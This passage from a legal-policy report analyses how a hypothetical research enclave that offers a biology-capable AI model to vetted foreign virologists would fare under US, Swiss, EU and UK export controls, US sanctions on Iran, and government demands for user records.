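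A fast procedure has some merit, because a rule that takes months of consultation comes too late if a model really does provide usable weapons. But Kessler's answer deals with only half of the legal basis. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick the narrower question of whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps that, on their reading, § 4817(b)(2) requires before it can treat something as an emerging technology. Kessler's power to send an "is informed" letter without other departments doesn't show that he can skip those steps.

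Kessler also told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. He was referring to a 2 June executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to share powerful models with the government up to 30 days before release. This gives the hypothetical company a reason to show officials the model and the enclave's safeguards before the first user logs in.

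### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

The dispute over remote access reached a court on 23 June, when Legion LegalTech sued in Washington to have the order annulled. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question. No ruling seems to have followed.

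Congress could settle the matter by enacting the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access", meaning a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the sponsors had in mind Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. The bill's wording, however, covers any item under the statute. It would cover the virologist working from Nairobi if the model were a controlled item. If she flew to Virginia and used a terminal beside the servers, it arguably wouldn't, although the deemed export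 rule would still apply to her.

The bill also weakens the department's position in the meantime. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. In August the bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate hasn't passed it by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS released an interim rule on advanced chips on 16 November 2026 without waiting for Congress, and it was due to take effect on publication three days later (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not cover access to AI models,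 and eight Chinese scientists scoring proteins would probably use far less computing power than the threshold.

The rule matters to an enclave mainly because it departs from old BIS advice. In opinions on cloud computing from 2009 to 2014, the bureau advised that a company renting out computing capacity exports nothing, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that advice, and adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 chip rules banned such arrangements all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with amusement. An operator whose whole plan depends on the old opinions is taking a considerable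 risk.

### What the same order would cost the enclave

Suppose the hypothetical company had received the same letter at the same minute, and its enclave had come back on the same day as Fable 5. The enclave would have been closed for 18 full days, from 13 to 30 June. If the company had done what Anthropic did and shut everyone out, its 100 users would have lost 1,800 researcher-days. If it had been able to separate users by verified nationality, only the 60 foreigners would have lost access, at a cost of 1,080 researcher-days. (Leaving out weekends reduces both figures by a third.)

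The 40 Americans account for the entire difference of 720 days. Securing those days would be fairly easy because an enclave, unlike a public chatbot, already has everyone's passport details. The operator would have to record each user's citizenship and US immigration status in a form its login system can use, and build a way to suspend one group without affecting the other. It should also record employers, because an American who works for an institute in Nairobi may count as a route to a foreign organisation.

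Staffing is a harder problem. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access along with its customers, and the enclave's foreign employees would too. If the Brazilian biochemist were the only person who checks results, the 40 Americans could still run the model but couldn't take anything out. The company therefore needs enough American citizens and green card holders to run every step on their own, including maintaining the model.

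It also has to track indirect use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace every internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model, since a foreign employee may be using it without logging in. The enclave's isolated machines make such use easier to trace, but a shared password, as in the UK Biobank leak, would defeat the arrangement.

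But all of this protects people other than the foreign researchers the enclave is meant to serve. The virologist loses 18 days either way. The partial release of 26 June wouldn't have helped her, because it covered foreigners who worked for listed American institutions, and her institute is Kenyan.

Sorting users by nationality might even prolong the wait. Part of the pressure to lift the June order came from Americans who had also lost the models, including the company that sued and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts who signed an open letter. This is speculation, but if the 40 Americans in the enclave had kept working, fewer people in Washington would have had a reason to complain. Anthropic, a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, could also get daily talks with the government, which a small enclave operator couldn't count on. For every further 30 days of waiting, the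 60 foreigners would lose 1,800 researcher-days.

A backup model would help them more. The June order named two models, and Anthropic's customers could still use the older ones. An operator could keep a weaker model ready, or one from a developer outside the United States, so that a letter restricting the main model doesn't stop all work. The virologist would get worse predictions in the meantime, and the operator would have to check the backup's export status before relying on it.

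## Export controls when the enclave is outside the United States

The US company might respond to an order like the one of June 2026 by moving the whole enclave abroad, for example by handing it to an independent Swiss operator in Geneva. The virologist's table may then come under two sets of export controls, the American ones because the model is American and the Swiss ones because the table leaves Switzerland.

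### US controls after the move

The company first has to export the weights to Geneva. If the weights count as EAR technology for a listed virus, the company needs no licence, because Switzerland belongs to the Australia Group. It would need a licence for a model of ricin, and authorisation from the State Department for a model that counts as ITAR technical data.

The EAR still apply to the weights in Geneva. Sending them on to a third country is a re-export, and so is releasing technology or source code in Geneva to someone who isn't Swiss. BIS calls the second case a deemed re-export and assigns the person a country by the same rule it uses for deemed exports.

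An exception in BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* makes this manageable for most staff. An operator with permission to hold the technology may share it with a foreigner if the operator knows US law would allow an export to her country. A French engineer could therefore maintain the American model in Geneva without a US licence. If the Brazilian biochemist moved there from Virginia on a temporary permit, she might still need a licence, unless another exception covered her.

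The operator also has to be careful with passwords, because anyone who hands over access information knowing that it will release controlled technology or software needs the same permission as for sending the technology or software itself. For this purpose, BIS counts object code as well as source code. The rule matters for an administrator's key, which opens the weights, but it probably doesn't affect the virologist, whose login doesn't open them.

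The table of scores is the hardest item to assess under the EAR, because a computer in Geneva produced it with an American model. The EAR apply to a foreign-made item if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value (the "de minimis" rule). They also apply to some foreign-made items that contain no American content but were made with American technology (the "foreign direct product" rules). The University of Bern's *FAQ* warns its researchers that a result obtained with US technology may acquire US origin, depending on the size of the US share.

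It's hard to see how to calculate the American share of a table of scores. It could be nearly everything, since the model made all the predictions, or nearly nothing, since the table contains none of the weights, so a cautious operator would treat the table as American. The exporter can skip the calculation if the item wouldn't need a licence for its destination, so the question matters for Nairobi but not for Paris.

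Americans on the Geneva staff are also still bound by the US rule against assisting biological weapons work, even if the model is Swiss. The June 2026 letter covered transfers between and within foreign countries, so a Geneva enclave that held one of the two models would have needed licences too.

### The US control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights themselves. It required a licence to export, re-export or transfer the weights of the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also wanted weights to be stored abroad only under strict security conditions.

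On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later it still hadn't rescinded the rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the rule "remains legally in effect". The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the limitation period for violations is five years. A company that ships covered weights in late 2026 is therefore relying on officials not to reverse the announced policy before late 2031.

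The hypothetical model is very probably below the threshold, since a specialist model of viral proteins needs far less computing than a leading chatbot. The rule could still affect an enclave that also installs a large general-purpose model to help users plan their work. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also list models with particular technical characteristics under 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List. An entry based on biological capability could cover the hypothetical model however little computing went into it.

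### What Swiss law adds

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Goods Control Act* (1996) defines technology as information for the development, manufacture or use of goods, unless it is generally accessible or serves pure scientific research. Passing controlled technology to someone abroad without a licence can bring up to three years in prison, or ten in serious cases. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) issues the licences.

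Emailing the table to Nairobi is an export under these rules, and so is putting it on a Geneva server for the virologist to open at home. The University of Bern tells its staff to get authorisation before they travel if they will need listed technology from its servers. Running the model from Nairobi is probably not an export, because countries generally don't treat the use of cloud software as one if no executable software is transferred, according to the compliance guide Global Sanctions. As in Virginia, the results are the main problem. Using Geneva's free port doesn't avoid the controls, because the Swiss Federal Council's *Goods Control Ordinance* (2016) also applies in customs-free zones.

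Switzerland is stricter than the United States on paper, because it requires a licence for listed items whatever the destination (SECO, *Legal Basis and forms*), but an operator can get a general licence for a list of favoured countries. The Swiss government extended that list to the whole European Economic Area from 1 July 2026 (Swiss Federal Council, *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states*, 2026). The University of Bern's general licence also covers the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and several other countries.

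India belongs to the Australia Group, but it is not on the university's list or among the July additions. An Indian scientist who needs no licence to use the enclave in Virginia might therefore need one in Geneva. For countries not on the list, such as Kenya, SECO can grant an individual licence or, under the Goods Control Ordinance, an "exceptional" general licence that covers repeated exports.

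The Swiss research exemption is also narrower than the American one. It covers work that isn't directed primarily at a practical aim, which probably excludes a vaccine project. Planning to publish the work doesn't exempt it either. The University of Bern's *Export control scenarios* explains that the first publication of listed technology needs a licence, whereas in the United States research is outside the controls if the researchers are free to publish it.

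Switzerland's Goods Control Ordinance also requires exporters to ask SECO for a licence for unlisted items if they know or have reason to believe the items are intended for biological weapons. If the measles researcher's queries began to look like weapons work, the operator would have to stop and ask SECO for a licence.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces. Exporting includes making technology available electronically to people outside the Union, or describing it to them over the telephone. An unlisted item needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be meant for biological weapons. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, and member states may extend the licence requirement to exporters who have grounds for suspicion.

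The regulation has separate rules for technical assistance, which would include a staff scientist's advice on how to read the scores. Such assistance needs a licence only if there is a link to weapons or to certain military uses. The rule can apply inside the EU, to help given to a "resident of a third country temporarily present" there. If the virologist visited an enclave in Lyon, she would come within this wording because she lives in Kenya, but a Kenyan who lived in Lyon would not.

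*Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), a British government guidance document, defines the destination of a transfer as the recipient's location, regardless of where the servers are. Sharing a screen with someone overseas can need a licence. The guidance also states that storing technology uploaded from abroad on a British server, and then sending it on, isn't a licensable transfer from the UK. An American company running a server in Manchester from Virginia might therefore need no British licence for its users, while a British operator of the same server would.

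When someone suspects weapons use, British controls also cover transfers within the UK and the acts of British nationals anywhere in the world, according to *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*. A Briton on the Geneva help desk would have to consider both British and Swiss rules.

### Destination or nationality

Unlike the United States, the European hosts license mainly by destination rather than by the nationality of people already in the country. According to the University of Bern, Swiss controls generally don't apply to foreigners who gain access to listed items within Switzerland, except for nationals of certain embargoed countries and people under individual sanctions. According to the British guidance, UK controls "are not based on nationality", apart from the rules for Britons overseas.

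For controlled results from a model of the host's own making, the difference looks like this:

| Host | Results sent to a Kenyan in Nairobi | Results shown to a Kenyan living in the host country on a temporary permit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence | Licence |
| Switzerland | Licence | Generally none |
| European Union | Licence | None, unless another rule applies |
| United Kingdom | Licence | None, unless for weapons use outside the UK |

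A short visit wouldn't help the virologist much. She could read her table in Geneva without a Swiss licence, but taking it home to Nairobi would be an export. The University of Bern advises its researchers to check the rules before they share knowledge with a visiting foreign scientist, presumably for this reason.

### The 60 foreign applicants, with a US model and with a Swiss one

We keep the assumptions of the earlier count and also assume that everyone except the Iranian in Lausanne works in their own country, and that the results of a US model count as American wherever the servers are.

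| Applicants | US model in Virginia | US model in Geneva | Swiss model in Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 from other Australia Group countries | No licence | Swiss general licence for most | Swiss general licence for most |
| 15 Brazilians and Kenyans | US licence | US and Swiss licences | Swiss licence |
| 8 Chinese nationals | US licence, unlikely | US and Swiss licences, unlikely | Swiss licence, uncertain |
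| Iranian in Lausanne | US licence, unlikely | US licence, unlikely | Depends on the Swiss embargo |
| Iranian in Tehran | US licence, unlikely | US and Swiss licences, unlikely | Swiss licence, unlikely |

With the US model, nobody gains from moving the enclave outside the United States. The virologist is worse off because she now needs permission from two governments. If the results didn't count as American, the users would be in the position shown in the last column, but to rely on that, the operator would need a US ruling or a lawyer willing to risk advising it.

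With a Swiss model, nine people might gain, though none could be sure of admission. Different officials would decide the eight Chinese researchers' applications, and the Iranian in Lausanne is already in Switzerland. The 15 Brazilians and Kenyans would need a Swiss licence instead of an American one, which would help them only if SECO were quicker or more sympathetic.

The result would be very different if the Brazilian, Kenyan and Chinese scientists all had temporary posts at a university in Geneva. All 23 could generally use the Swiss model without a licence as long as the results stayed in Switzerland, but they would probably all need American licences to use the US model, because of the deemed re-export rule. So a Geneva host helps foreign researchers most if they move there, provided the model isn't American.

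According to the University of Bern, technology developed in Switzerland has Swiss origin whatever the nationalities of the team, so a model built there by foreigners can be Swiss. But a Swiss developer who started from an American company's closed weights would have to take the American content rules into account. Starting from an openly published American model would be safer, since the EAR don't cover published technology.

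### Shared lists and separate decisions

The countries' lists differ little because they have common origins. The European Union's *List of Dual-Use Items* implements the Australia Group's controls, among others, and the Swiss list is identical to the EU's. An operator therefore can't free the virologist from licensing by finding a host that leaves Rift Valley fever virus off its list. But each government decides for itself whom to license, which countries a general licence covers and what counts as research.

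Countries can also add items of their own to their control lists. Switzerland introduced national controls on new technologies from 1 May 2025 because agreement in the multilateral groups had stalled (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods*, 2025). EU member states can control unlisted items for reasons of public security. These national additions tend to converge, though. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the European Commission recommended in April 2025 that members exchange draft lists before adopting them, and that Switzerland and its main trading partners had committed to coordinate. If one of these countries decided to control models that predict vaccine escape, others might well follow.

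A host country's foreign policy can affect its exports to the United States. On 20 March 2026 the Swiss government stopped granting new licences for war materiel to states involved in the armed conflict in Iran, including the United States. Dual-use exports to those states are still possible but face closer scrutiny, according to the Swiss law firm Walder Wyss (2026). If the enclave were in Geneva, the 40 American applicants would also be foreigners, and Swiss neutrality could delay their results.

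Switzerland may also tighten its rules for foreigners who already live there. *Knowledge Security in Switzerland* (Sudan, 2025), a report by a working group of Swiss universities, finds gaps in the law on screening individuals and on admitting students and researchers, and recommends better regulation. It also warns that a country with weak safeguards could lose its place in international research programmes. If Parliament responds with nationality checks, the 23 scientists in Geneva could lose the advantage they moved for.

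## Checking users, suppliers and the operator against sanctions

US sanctions forbid supplying almost anything to people in Iran. An American operator therefore couldn't run the model for the Iranian in Tehran even if he studied measles, which is on no control list, and wanted only a table of harmless scores.

Export controls depend first on the item, then on its destination and, in the United States, the recipient's nationality. Sanctions depend instead on whether a person is on a list, who owns her institution, or where she ordinarily lives, often regardless of what the operator supplies. The rules on Iran, in eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), cover services as well as goods and technology. A service counts if the operator performs it for someone in Iran, or if someone there receives the benefit. Running the model, checking the scores and explaining them on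 a call would all be services.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs these programmes, some of which cover only listed persons and others a whole territory. The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) names Cuba, Iran, North Korea and certain Russian-controlled parts of Ukraine as the most comprehensive cases. Russia isn't among them, so a scientist isn't excluded merely for living in Moscow, though she might be for living in Sevastopol. But her institute or its bank may be on a list. OFAC sanctioned the Russian bank VTB in September 2026, for example, under an order about Iran's economy, according to National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026). US export controls would probably exclude her anyway.

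### Four parties to check

The operator compares each user's name with OFAC's list of sanctioned persons. Many entries give a date of birth and a passport number, so an operator with the user's passport on file can quickly tell whether a match is the same person or someone with the same name. The operator also has to ask where the user lives, on what permit and for how long.

**The employing institution.** An institution can be under sanctions without being on a sanctions list. OFAC sanctions apply to any organisation in which sanctioned persons together own half or more, so two sanctioned owners with 25% each are enough. They also cover the Iranian government and everything it owns or controls, listed or not. This probably includes a state university in Tehran and anyone acting on its behalf abroad.

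An American operator can't accept money from a sanctioned source. An American funder may not finance a foreigner's dealings if US law would forbid the funder to carry them out itself. A US charity that supports an enclave in Geneva would therefore want to know whether its grant pays for services to users in Iran.

**The operator.** A foreign company has to follow the US rules on Iran if a US person owns at least half of it, holds most of its board seats or otherwise controls it. A "US person" is a US citizen, a green card holder, a US company or anyone in the United States. If the foreign company breaks the rules, the US person that owns or controls it is liable for the civil penalty. A Geneva subsidiary of a Virginia company would therefore have to follow the same Iran rules as its parent.

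That rule would not apply to an independent Swiss foundation, but it would still apply to the foundation's American employees, who may not approve or facilitate a transaction that would be illegal for an American. The American who vets applicants in Geneva would have to stay out of the Tehran application. The company in Virginia probably couldn't forward it to Geneva either, since the regulations forbid Americans to refer to foreigners any business they would have to refuse themselves. Individuals can face penalties, and in September 2026 one person agreed to pay $1,427,230 over consulting services to an Iranian software company.

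### Exemptions for information and academic work

US sanctions on Iran exempt information in any format, but only if it already exists in full when the operator sends it. The exemption does not cover information that the United States controls for export on non-proliferation grounds. The operator could therefore send the Tehran scientist a published paper, but not scores that the model computes at his request.

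A separate licence lets Americans edit and publish manuscripts by Iranian academics, and for that purpose an Iranian state university doesn't count as part of the government. A researcher at one of these universities might therefore have less trouble publishing in an American journal than getting results from an American enclave.

Until August 2026 there were also general licences, which are standing permissions for anyone who meets the conditions. The broadest for universities was OFAC's *General License G* (2014). It allowed student exchanges and some online teaching, but never the export of software or technology to Iran, so it wouldn't have let him use the enclave.

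OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended it indefinitely on 24 August, along with licences for conferences and for teaching in third countries. Institutions had until 8 September to wind down the affected activities.

That leaves an individual licence. The University of California tells its staff to expect a wait of 3 to 12 months or longer. OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) introduced a presumption of denial from 10 September, except where the law requires a licence or in circumstances such as a risk to life. A vaccine researcher might persuade officials during an outbreak, but would have a much weaker case for a project that may produce a vaccine in eight years.

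The suspensions left one route open, for Iranians who enter the United States on student or exchange visas. They may do what the visa allows. Students who ordinarily live in Iran may receive technology they need for their course if it is not on any control list and does not need a Commerce Department licence. In Virginia, such a student might be able to see the measles table, but not one for Rift Valley fever.

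### Sanctions in a neutral country

A neutral host country can still have sanctions, as Switzerland does. Its Embargo Act of 2002 lets the federal government enforce sanctions adopted by the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's main trading partners (in practice, the EU). Switzerland must apply UN sanctions because it is a UN member, but it decides for itself whether to follow the EU. Since February 2022 it has adopted most of the EU's measures against Russia.

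UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. They mainly target nuclear and missile work, arms, and listed people and firms, so they don't in themselves forbid a vaccine scientist in Tehran from using a Swiss computer. The EU restored wider sanctions at the same time. A Swiss operator would have to ask SECO, which administers both sanctions and export licences, which of these measures Switzerland applies. A French engineer on its staff would have to follow EU sanctions in any case, because they bind EU citizens abroad.

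The Swiss authorities also enforce their rules. In early February 2026 the financial regulator, FINMA (2026), withdrew the licence of MBaer Merchant Bank in Zurich, which held 4.9 billion francs for its clients. FINMA had found that the bank carried out transactions for people on sanctions lists and helped clients get around asset freezes. FINMA's investigation started with client groups linked to the Russia sanctions or to criminal cases. MBaer appealed, and a court stopped FINMA from closing the bank while the appeal was pending.

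On 26 February, the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, which would have cut the bank off from the US financial system. MBaer dropped its appeal the next day and went into liquidation.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reported in July that the Treasury had never finalised the proposal. But banks couldn't safely wait for a final rule, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) advised them to act as if the restrictions already applied. Chavez attributes MBaer's decision to withdraw its appeal to the threat of losing access to dollars. The timing fits, although FINMA doesn't give the bank's reasons. The American proposal probably ended MBaer's resistance to a closure that the Swiss had already ordered.

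An enclave that vets virologists has little in common with a bank that FINMA says took 98% of its latest assets from high-risk clients. The case matters to the operator mainly because the operator's own bank will know about it, and may drop a small client rather than have to explain to the US Treasury why it handled payments from Tehran.

### American suppliers

The operator's technology suppliers may be a bigger weakness than its bank. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to press reports, Khan then lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

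Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. It later corrected this testimony. By then, Chavez writes, reporting had indicated that the company warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

It isn't clear from this account who finally disconnected him. But it seems well supported that sanctions on one official put a whole institution's email at risk, although the institution was neither American nor the target. If the Treasury listed the enclave's director or one of its users, an American cloud company might likewise refuse to keep the machines running until that person was removed. A contract wouldn't prevent this, because a sanctions order overrides it, but back-up suppliers would limit the damage. The operator should therefore list every American company it depends on, including those that provide its logins, email and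 video calls.

An operator with no American suppliers could still come under "secondary" sanctions, which the United States uses against foreigners for their dealings with other foreigners. In August OFAC gained the power to list people who operate in Iran's technology sector, but it didn't define the sector (International Trade Insights, 2026). Anyone in the world who assists such people or has a significant transaction with them also risks sanctions (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Increases Sanctions Pressure On Iran Through “Operation Economic Outcast”*, 2026).

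The risk to the operator itself looks small, because a university virologist doesn't obviously work in the technology sector and a few tables of scores would hardly count as a significant transaction.

The operator's bank may disagree, which could make it difficult even to charge the Tehran scientist a user fee. By early September the US Treasury had proposed to cut off the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr and had frozen a Turkish bank's US assets, both over business with Iran (Mondaq, *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures*, 2026). In November it listed more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals that it says help Iran move money (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks*, 2026).

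The Treasury also offers informants anywhere in the world 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026). Any current or former employee who knows of a violation could therefore profit from reporting the operator.

### The two Iranian applicants

| Operator | Iranian in Lausanne, on a temporary permit | Iranian in Tehran |
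|---|---|---|
| US company in Virginia | Doubtful, depends on where she ordinarily lives | Forbidden without a licence |
| Its subsidiary in Geneva | Doubtful, for the same reason | Forbidden without a licence |
| Independent Swiss operator, US model | Sanctions probably allow it, but a US export licence is unlikely | Probably forbidden as a re-export |
| Independent Swiss operator, Swiss model | Probably allowed | Depends on Swiss sanctions and an export licence; the bank may object |

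The entry for Tehran in the third row comes from a separate rule for people and companies that aren't US persons. They may not knowingly pass American technology on to Iran if it needs a US export licence. The rule exempts technology that was substantially transformed abroad into a foreign product, or that makes up less than 10% of such a product's value. A lawyer could argue that a table computed in Geneva is a new Swiss product, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that argument for a list of vaccine-escape mutations.

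The Lausanne case is harder because the US regulations refer to people "ordinarily resident in Iran" without defining the phrase. A person can leave Iran and still be ordinarily resident there, since General License G referred to people in that position. *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.544*, a commentary on the regulations, notes that exchange students typically count as resident in their home country.

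The licence for teaching in third countries supports the same conclusion. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026) describes how the licence let American universities enrol and hire such people abroad. The universities would hardly have needed it if moving abroad were enough to lift the restrictions.

A doctoral student who plans to return to Tehran next year may well count as resident in Iran. An American operator could reasonably argue that the ban on services depends on who receives the benefit, and that her results will stay in a Swiss laboratory. But the operator should put that argument to OFAC before admitting her, and would still need the export licence.

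Permanent residence in Switzerland would help her with sanctions as well as export controls, because it would be hard to claim that she ordinarily lives in Iran. The operator would still need to ask whether an Iranian institution employs her, pays her or expects her results.

### Signs that the checks are failing

Refusing everyone with an Iranian passport is the clearest sign that an operator has mistaken sanctions for a ban based on nationality. The University of California asks its staff to report activities that involve Iran, Iranian institutions or people located in Iran, and doesn't mention nationality. Under the sanctions rules, an Iranian with a green card is a US person, yet this operator would turn her away. The confusion probably arises because nationality does matter for US export licences. The operator should record citizenship and residence separately and give the legal reason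 for each refusal.

Some operators will make the opposite mistake and treat a Swiss address as proof that a user raises no sanctions concern. If the Lausanne scientist's project has a partner in Tehran who will receive the table, the benefit reaches Iran whatever permit she holds. The vetting file should name everyone who will receive the results.

OFAC added names in several rounds between August and November 2026, so an operator that screens users only on admission will miss anyone listed later. Permissions can change too, and a file that still relies on General License G has been out of date since 24 August.

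## Finding out which governments can obtain user records

Export and sanctions checks give an operator more information about each user. When the virologist in Nairobi receives her first table of scores, the enclave already holds a file on her that would interest her competitors, her own government and several foreign governments.

| Record | Why it matters to the user | How a rival state could use it | What an investigator could learn |
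|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and residence data | It ties her real name to work on a dangerous virus | To trace her or refuse her a visa | Who was behind a login |
| Vetting file | It names her funders, referees and plans | To map who works on which pathogen, and whom to recruit or pressure | Whether the stated project was real |
| Unpublished sequences | Another group could publish or patent first | To learn of an outbreak before her government announces it | Whether she had a strain nobody had reported |
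| Queries | They reveal her hypotheses | To see where a vaccine programme is heading | Whether she strayed from her project |
| Results | They show where her vaccine fails | As a list of mutations that defeat the vaccine | What left the enclave |

The operator can't catch misuse without these records. A single query about antibody escape looks the same whether it comes from a vaccine designer or someone designing a weapon, and it usually takes a pattern of queries over weeks to identify the second. Anthropic adopted a 30-day retention period for Fable 5 for a similar reason, to detect attacks on the model's safeguards. But a government can demand any records an operator keeps. An operator that kept none would have none to hand over, but it would also fail to notice a user who slowly collected all 9,500 single-mutation scores for a protein.

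### US warrants and the CLOUD Act

Federal prosecutors get records from online services mainly under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. They need different permission for different records:

- for a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times, a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval
- for other logs, a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation
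- for the content of communications, a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause (the Act accepts less for some older content, but prosecutors generally get warrants anyway)

The virologist's queries and sequences would probably count as content. The warrant requirement matters more to her than to an American because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment's protection against searches doesn't cover a foreigner's property abroad.

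In 2016 an appeals court ruled that a warrant couldn't force Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Congress reversed that ruling in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce anything in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. US authorities use this power regularly. Chavez points out that Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 includes a case in which the company had to produce a European business customer's content.

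The CLOUD Act doesn't define "control". American courts usually ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the records, and some ask only whether it could get them in practice. A Virginia company controls the files of its Geneva subsidiary under either test. It has no legal right to the files of an independent Swiss foundation. But if its engineers maintain the model remotely and can open the user database, a court that applies the practical test might order the company to produce those files. The company should therefore give up that access when it hands over the enclave. The Act doesn't give American courts power over a foreign operator that has no connection with the United States.

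A provider can object that the order would make it break another country's law. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for this, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force, but Switzerland and Brazil have none. A provider facing a conflict with Swiss law would have to rely on comity, the principle that courts respect other countries' laws, which gives the judge much more discretion.

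### Whether a closed enclave is covered

The Stored Communications Act applies to two kinds of service, and a closed enclave doesn't fit clearly into either. One kind, a "remote computing service", stores or processes data for the public. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois ruled that a company wasn't serving the public when it let outside consultants use its email system, and an enclave that admits 100 vetted scientists seems similar. But an enclave that advertises worldwide and accepts anyone who meets its published criteria seems more like a public service, even though users must apply.

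An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages and doesn't have to be open to the public. If the enclave has a chat channel between users and staff, the Act probably covers those messages, even if it doesn't cover the queries.

An American operator gains little by falling outside the Act. A grand jury can subpoena documents from any company within the court's jurisdiction, and no judge has to find probable cause first. In the 1980s, American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, about $1.8 million for its delay in producing records from Caribbean branches, although local secrecy law restricted their release. An uncovered enclave might therefore have to hand over the virologist's queries on weaker grounds than a covered one. But it would be freer to warn her, because federal grand jury rules generally don't require a subpoena's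 recipient to keep it secret, while the Act lets a court forbid a covered provider to tell the customer about a demand.

Secrecy orders can prevent a customer from ever learning that the government has her data. Google has challenged such orders in a federal appeals court on free speech grounds, and Chavez says providers also press the government to approach the customer directly.

### Section 702 after its lapse

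Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets U.S. intelligence agencies secretly make American providers help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a criminal case. A court approves the programme once a year, but not each target. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of people a year.

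The agency can target the 60 foreign applicants, whom we assume to be working abroad, if it is seeking foreign intelligence, but it can't target the 40 Americans. The statute counts information about the spread of weapons of mass destruction as foreign intelligence, so someone who asks a model how a virus escapes vaccines could plausibly be a target. A closed enclave in Virginia could also receive such an order, because in 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include most service businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

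Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of the part of the Act that contains it, but little has changed so far. Collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), and companies are still legally required to comply. In November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of foreign communications collected hadn't fallen substantially, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (Banner and Backbone). He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies started to refuse to comply.

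Congress hasn't agreed on how to renew the law. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress convenes, while Senator Ron Wyden and others want major reforms first. Their best-known demand is that agencies get a warrant before searching the material for Americans' communications, which would not protect the virologist.

If the orders run out in March without a new law, the US government can still get individual surveillance orders from the same court, a route that Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) recommends for urgent cases. It can also tap networks abroad under Executive Order 12333 without any provider's help. The lapse of Section 702 is therefore not a good reason to choose a US host, and an operator can't count on a Swiss host to keep American intelligence out altogether.

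### What Swiss authorities can demand

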